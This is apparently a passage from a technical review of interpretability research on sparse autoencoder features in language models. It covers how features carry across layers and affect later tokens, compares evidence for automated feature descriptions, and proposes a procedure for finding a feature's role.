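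Features with matching weights could still differ in meaning. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) checked this between layers 5 and 6 by comparing automatically written explanations of matched features. The average similarity was 0.682 for the strongest matches and 0.157 for the weakest. Most of the strongest matches were features for single names, such as "Cruz" and "Scott". This is good evidence that simple input features persist from one layer to the next in the lower part of a model, but it gives little indication of how many reach the top.

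Features can also be matched between later layers, though imperfectly. *Mechanistic Permutability* (2024) tested this between layers 19 and 20 and found that match quality depends on how many features are active at once, with accurate matching becoming harder above 100. Approximating a later layer with features from an earlier one also increased the model's loss more than using the later layer's own SAE did. Small matching failures add up over many layers. If each step kept 90% of features and the failures were independent, only about 35% would remain after ten steps.

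A match also does not prove that a feature was merely carried forward, because a later MLP may have strengthened the same vector, or removed it and written it again. *Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery* (2026) therefore separates features that are already in the stream from features that an MLP adds. It looks for cases where a feature from each group together predict a later feature, and examines whether comparing pairs of decoder vectors is enough to find them.

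Sun and colleagues looked for frequently active features in Gemma 2 2B whose strength rises or falls with distance from a boundary in the text. Features that track distance from the start of the whole text appear throughout the model, including the late layers, while those that track distance from the start of a sentence or paragraph are prominent only before layer 10. The late-layer features are consistent with position information being carried forward from earlier layers, although the model could also be recomputing it.

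Only some recent open dictionaries allow a direct test of whether a late-layer feature is carried forward from an early layer or written by a late one. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares these dictionaries. Gemma Scope 2, for the Gemma 3 models, includes SAEs for the residual stream, attention outputs and MLP outputs at every layer, as well as transcoders. A researcher could take late residual-stream features that strongly match a feature in an early layer and check whether the late MLP or attention writes anything similar. If neither does, the feature would be a carried one. *Qwen-Scope* (2026) covers every layer of seven Qwen models, but only the residual stream, so its dictionaries can't separate carried features from newly written ones by themselves.

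A transcoder can still have late features with contextual triggers. For example, a layer-24 MLP might read the "legal document" vector and use it to promote "pursuant". The vector would already be in the stream, but its effect on "pursuant" would be new, so a label based only on context would omit what the layer contributes. When a late layer merely carries a feature, it contributes nothing new, so the input description is better. The feature may still affect the output slightly, since anything left in the stream adds to the divisor in the final normalization.

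### Information for later tokens

A feature may also have little effect on the next token because it is more useful further on in the text. This can't explain features in the output of the last layer, because no attention follows it, and features just below have few opportunities to affect later tokens. In Gemma 2 2B, whose layers are numbered 0 to 25, attention in layers 24 and 25 can carry the output of the layer 23 MLP to later tokens, but only attention in layer 25 can carry the output of the layer 24 MLP. Attention runs before the MLP in each layer, so nothing can carry the output of the layer 25 MLP to later tokens. Stolfo and colleagues chose to study neurons in the last MLP partly because these neurons can't interact with other layers.

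A feature can help the model process later tokens by contributing to its position's key, which affects how strongly those tokens attend to the position, or to its position's value, which is the content they copy from it. Neither contribution has to align with any token's unembedding vector.

Liu and Deng measured the effect on keys with the same simulation they used to find query specialists. A feature is a "key hub" if, in at least one head, the ten features that attend to it most strongly would give it more than 25% of their attention on average. They found key hubs at every depth they could test. In the two Gemma-2 models, the number of key hubs alternates between higher and lower from one layer to the next, which matches the models' alternation between attention to nearby tokens and attention to the full text.

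Ablation supports the label. Removing a key hub changed later tokens' attention to its position more than removing a comparison feature did in 88% to 98% of pairs, with median ratios of 9 to 37. This shows that the features influence later tokens' attention, but not that the change affects what the model writes. The simulation also treats each feature as if it were alone at its position, whereas a real key combines all the active features.

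Query specialists change what their own token attends to, rather than how later tokens attend to it. Gurnee and colleagues found neurons in GPT-2 Medium that make a head attend to the first token of the text, which usually contributes little, so the head is effectively switched off. Their main example is a neuron in layer 4 whose function is quite specific, although it involves no particular word.

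Late-layer features probably affect later tokens less often than middle-layer features do. Lindsey and colleagues infer from the typical shape of their pruned graphs that the model usually fetches information from earlier tokens in its lower layers and does the rest of the computation at the final position. But the graphs hold attention patterns fixed, so they omit any effect on the keys and may understate the role of late key hubs.

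Late features also have less opportunity to affect later computation. If attention first moves a feature's information to a later token in the last layer, only that layer's MLP can process it, and it can affect only the prediction at that position. In Gemma 2 9B, by contrast, about ten layers remain after the heads carry the rhyme forward, in which the model can turn a sound into a word.

To identify a late feature that serves later tokens, one could ablate it at a single position and compare the change in the next-token prediction there with the changes at later positions. If the effect is mainly at later positions, a description of the feature's input is usually better than a token list. Computation at later tokens has to locate a position by what it contains, such as the end of a line or a person's name, which the input description captures. The input description is still incomplete, because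 a feature with the same trigger can go unused at later tokens, as with the two "-ight" features in Gemma and Llama.

The last layer's SAE can contain features that matter to later tokens, despite the limit on what that layer can pass on. If a vector was already in the residual stream at the end of layer 24, attention in layer 25 can carry it to later tokens, and the layer-25 SAE still has to reconstruct it. Ablating the layer-25 feature would then leave every later token unchanged, even though the same information was used from layer 24.

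## Describing a feature when its layer is a poor guide

Dictionaries contain too many features for people to label by hand, so researchers usually have a language model write the descriptions. The most common method gives this model excerpts of text that activate the feature, but these provide no direct evidence of what the feature does. The depth gradient suggests describing early features by their input and late ones by their output. This rule suits many features but gives misleading or incomplete labels for the exceptions.

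### Three sources of evidence

Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, compared three kinds of evidence, with GPT-4o mini as the labeller:

- MaxAct uses activating text. Researchers run the model over a large collection of text and give the labeller the few excerpts with the highest activations, along with the activation on each token.
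- VocabProj multiplies the feature's decoder vector by the unembedding, as Liu and Deng do for their output reading. The labeller sees the 50 highest and 50 lowest tokens.
- TokenChange forces the feature to a high activation in 32 random passages of 32 tokens each and averages the change in every token's logit over all positions. The labeller sees the 20 tokens at each end of the list.

VocabProj captures only direct effects. TokenChange runs the model, so it also includes effects through later features and attention.

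The team tested each description against both the feature's inputs and its effect on the model's output. For the input test, Gemini 1.5 Pro read the description and wrote five sentences that should activate the feature and five unrelated ones. The team took the feature's strongest activation in each sentence, and the description passed if the average was higher for the first five. This test is lenient, because a description passes if the feature activates slightly on one of the first five sentences and stays at zero on the rest. Pass rates can still be far below 50%, since a sparse feature is often at zero on all ten sentences and a tie counts as a failure.

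For the output test, the researchers steered the feature while the model continued three short openings, such as "I think", for up to 25 tokens. They did the same with two random features. A judge model then read the description and chose which of the three sets of continuations best matched it, so guessing would succeed a third of the time.

In the paper's main results, MaxAct did best on the input test and the other two methods did best on the output test, with gaps of up to 15 to 30 percentage points. Additional results for SAEs in two models are less clear-cut. The table gives the percentage of descriptions that passed each test, with margins of error of about one to three points:

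| Evidence | Llama-3.1-8B, MLP (input, output) | GPT-2 Small, residual stream (input, output) | GPT-2 Small, MLP (input, output) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MaxAct | 56.4, 49.6 | 44.4, 44.1 | 39.7, 34.0 |
| VocabProj | 20.2, 48.2 | 23.7, 42.8 | 6.3, 38.3 |
| TokenChange | 25.4, 53.1 | 25.4, 43.4 | 6.1, 36.5 |
| All the evidence given to the labeller at once | 62.7, 51.6 | 60.4, 47.2 | 50.2, 37.1 |
| The three descriptions joined together | 39.1, 55.5 | 42.4, 46.9 | 24.4, 37.2 |

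MaxAct has a large advantage on the input test in all three cases, but the methods score similarly on the output test. For GPT-2's MLP features, descriptions based on activating text did no better on the output test than guessing.

Combining the evidence usually helped. In Gemma-2-2B, the combined methods beat the best single method by 6 to 10 points on both tests. In the two sets of MLP features, however, joining the three finished descriptions lowered the input score below MaxAct's, while giving the labeller all the evidence at once raised it. Gur-Arieh and colleagues suggest that a longer, more informative description makes it more likely that at least one token in the test sentences will activate the feature. If so, some of the gain on the input test comes from the test's leniency.

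The descriptions themselves are better evidence for combining the two ends. The team compared MaxAct (input) and VocabProj (output) descriptions for 100 Gemma features by hand. The two were similar for 41% of features. For 23%, the output description was a broader version of the input one, and for another 23% the two described different aspects that made sense together. The remaining 13% had no clear relation. In one example, a feature activates on text about competition in business and promotes the concept of war. Together, the two descriptions suggest phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war", which neither would suggest alone.

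### How description quality changes with depth

Averages by layer give the rule some support. Gur-Arieh and colleagues report that VocabProj gradually improves on the output test from early to later layers. *From Input to Output* scored TokenChange on Gemma-2-2B with its own output measure and found that the average rose from 0.11 at layer 0 to 0.46 at layer 24, with a dip at layer 12.

The inputs that activate a feature are harder to describe in late layers. On DAFI's first attempt, features correctly stayed inactive on 94% of near-miss prompts at layer 0 but on 74% at layer 24, so the first descriptions of late features were often too broad. After revision, layer 24 also reached 94%, which shows that the triggers of these features can be described but take more work to find.

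A layer can therefore indicate which end of a feature will probably be easier to describe, but not which end matters more for a particular feature or whether describing one end is enough.

### Where a layer rule goes wrong

Applying the rule to the exceptions gives these results:

| Feature | Evidence the rule selects | What the label would leave out |
|---|---|---|
| "Rabbit" in Haiku, active on the newline | Its promoted tokens, if its layer counts as late | The word is not due until the end of the line |
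| "Say a capital city" in layer 7 of Gemma-2-2B | The text that activates it | Any promotion of the names of capitals |
| The tourism feature in layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B | Either end, depending on the cutoff | The other end |
| A late feature that lowers "Austin" | The tokens it promotes most | The token it suppresses |
| A confidence feature in layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B | A list of mostly rare tokens | Its effect on the whole distribution |
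| A late SAE feature carried up from an early layer | A list of tokens it barely affects | Its clear trigger |
| A late key hub | A list of tokens that may have nothing in common | Its effect on what later tokens attend to |

The cutoff also creates inconsistencies between layers. Suppose the rule switches from input descriptions to output descriptions after layer 12, and a "legal document" feature is carried up from an early layer. The feature keeps that label in the layer-12 SAE, but its copy in layer 13 gets a label based on a list of output tokens. A reader would think the model had computed something new between the two layers.

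Output evidence alone is not enough to describe a feature that suppresses tokens. The label also has to include the direction of the effect, and a test of the label has to check each direction separately. Gur-Arieh and colleagues show the labeller both ends of the token list, but they chose not to distinguish between concepts that a feature promotes and concepts that it suppresses. Their output test also combines text generated with the feature forced up and text generated with it forced down. A label such as "Austin" could therefore pass whether the feature makes the word more or less likely.

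Some labelling prompts don't depend on depth. In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026), the labeller uses activating text as its main evidence at every layer, but gives a tight group of specific promoted tokens priority over a broader category. This should work well for a "say Austin" feature. In a model with tied embeddings, however, an early feature that only records the current word can also promote a tight group of tokens, and the labeller may mistake it for an output feature. *ADAG* (2026) uses one prompt to describe the text that activates a neuron and another to describe the continuations it contributes to, so the labeller doesn't have to choose between describing the neuron's input and its output.

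### An effect several tokens later

Even two separate descriptions can miss a planned word. In the Haiku couplet, the "rabbit" feature on the newline seems to have little effect on the next token, "His", but it strongly affects how the line ends.

If the "rabbit" feature behaves like the "green" feature, nearly all the text that activates it contains the word, so a labeller could easily miss the poems. *Circuit Insights* (2025) describes a variant of MaxAct that stores a feature's 1,000 strongest activations and gives the labeller a random 15. If ten of the 1,000 were on newlines before a rhyme, only about 14% of samples would include any of them. Even then, the labeller might treat a single newline as noise and write "the word 'rabbit'".

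The instructions can also rule out the right description. *ADAG*'s input prompt forbids any mention of words after the activating token, because the model has not processed them yet. Those words can't have caused the activation, but the rule also excludes "active before a line that will end in 'rabbit'", which is probably the simplest description of this use of the feature.

Next-token tests measure a planning feature's effect at the wrong position. If amplifying the "rabbit" feature on the newline raised the probability of "rabbit" as the next word from 0.001% to 0.01%, and its probability as the last word of the line from 5% to 70%, a next-token test would detect only the first, tiny change. DAFI measures changes in the logits at one output position and by default intervenes on the token that activates the feature most. For the "rabbit" feature, that token would usually be the word itself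 in ordinary text, so the result would describe what tends to follow "rabbit".

Identifying a planning feature requires generating more text, but that alone is not enough. Gur-Arieh and colleagues generate 25 tokens, enough for a line of verse, but they steer the feature at every position. The model might then write about rabbits whether the feature represents a plan to use the word, promotes it as the next token, or represents the topic. The description "the word 'rabbit'" would probably pass both of their tests without mentioning a plan.

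To reveal the plan, a researcher has to change the feature on the newline alone and let the model write the whole line, as in the original Haiku experiments. The result to compare is:

delayed effect = P(line ends in the word, with the change at the newline) − P(line ends in the word, without it)

This measure doesn't look for the word at a fixed distance, because the new line may be longer or shorter than the old one.

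A version that needs less compute keeps the original line and measures the logit of "rabbit" after "His hunger was like a starving", in one run with the change and one without. But if the model wrote those words to lead up to "rabbit", they may still make "rabbit" likely after the researcher has suppressed the plan. Because the text is fixed, this version also can't show whether the plan influenced the wording.

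### A procedure for finding a feature's role

The evidence supports a four-step procedure. It combines methods from separate studies, none of which tested the full sequence, and it is not a published standard.

#### Measure both ends at every layer

The researcher collects text that activates the feature, writes a description of the trigger, and tests it on matching prompts and near misses. The researcher then amplifies the feature in text that already activates it and records promoted and suppressed tokens separately. The final label should describe both the trigger and the effect on output tokens, unless they clearly express the same concept.

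Finding text that activates a feature takes a lot of computation for one feature but little per feature for many, because a single run over the text can record every feature. Gur-Arieh and colleagues estimate that covering all the MLP features in Gemma-2-2B this way takes 3.9 × 10¹⁶ operations, compared with 2.8 × 10¹⁴ for VocabProj. Their figure for TokenChange, 9.9 × 10¹³, seems too low. By their own rule of about six operations per parameter per token, steering one feature through 32 passages of 32 tokens takes roughly 1.2 × 10¹³ operations, so the published total would cover only about eight features. The VocabProj estimate implies about 240,000 features, and steering each one separately would take about 75 times as many operations as the run over the text. TokenChange takes fewer operations than that run only for up to about 3,000 features.

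Careful labelling also uses many language-model tokens. According to *From Input to Output*, TokenChange needs about 5,000 tokens per feature, while DAFI needs about 758,000. Describing one layer's dictionary of 16,000 features with DAFI would take about 12 billion tokens.

This step can miss triggers that are rare in the text collection. In some Gemma-2 SAEs, up to 29% of features appear "dead" because no text in the collection activates them. Gur-Arieh and colleagues used the features' output tokens to write new prompts and activated 62% of a sample of dead residual-stream features, but only 9% of dead MLP features. Most of the successful prompts were a single token after the marker that begins a text, which shows that the feature can activate but little about its role in ordinary writing. The output methods also work poorly for features that don't correspond to words, such as those that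 track position or regulate confidence. Measuring the entropy of the model's predictions in the same runs would help with features that regulate confidence.

#### Separate direct and indirect effects

The decoder vector and the unembedding give an estimate of the direct effect, though the final normalization introduces some error. To measure the total effect, a researcher can ablate the feature on text that activates it and compare the logits with those from a normal run. Repeating the ablation with later features held at their normal values shows how much of the effect does not depend on changes in those features. Hanna and Ameisen used this test on "accountant".

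Each prompt therefore needs three runs per feature, and the last run requires a dictionary for every later layer. The change can still affect later computation that those dictionaries don't capture. The total effect can also be close to zero when two routes cancel, as they might for "say aluminum". Researchers should measure the routes separately before labeling a feature "no effect on the output".

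A feature's effects through attention need a separate check. Liu and Deng's weight calculations can identify features likely to change attention in the next layer, but not in higher ones. For higher layers, the researcher can compare the attention patterns from the normal and ablated runs. This needs no extra runs, although the amount of data grows with the square of the text's length. A changed pattern may not affect the output, which the researcher could test by imposing only the changed patterns on an otherwise normal run. This test would still miss cases where the pattern stays the same but attention carries different content.

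#### Generate several tokens ahead

Generating whole lines for every feature would take too much compute. At a single position, 100 ten-token continuations with the change and 100 without it come to 2,000 tokens per feature, or 60 billion for the 30 million features in Haiku's CLT. Even then, the standard error of the difference could be as high as seven percentage points, so a small delayed effect would be hard to detect.

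The activations from the first step can narrow the search. A researcher could look for places where a word feature is active although the word has not appeared recently, and flag those where the word then appears within the next 20 tokens or so. In text written by people, the writer may not have chosen the word the model planned, so the search should also include text the model wrote, especially in forms where planning helps, such as rhyming verse.

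The researcher then generates complete lines or sentences from the flagged positions. This can miss a plan that takes effect after the generated text ends, or one the model can carry out in many different words. For a plan about a topic or a sound, the researcher has to score the whole continuation instead of searching for one word.

#### Vary the token position

Finally, the researcher repeats the intervention at each position from the flagged token to the last one before the word. A "say rabbit" feature should have its clearest effect at that last position, and a planned-word feature like Haiku's at the newline. A feature for the topic of rabbits might make the word more likely from many positions.

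Testing ten positions takes about ten times as much generation as testing one. Each intervention also needs to be compared with a similar-sized change to another feature. Without this control, a strong change that disrupts the line could look like evidence of a plan. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) includes a matched random control in its swap test for the Dallas prompt.

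A researcher who changes one position at a time can miss information that the model stores in two places, as Gemma 3 27B seems to do with its rhymes. If no single position has an effect, the researcher would have to test combinations, and ten positions make 45 pairs.
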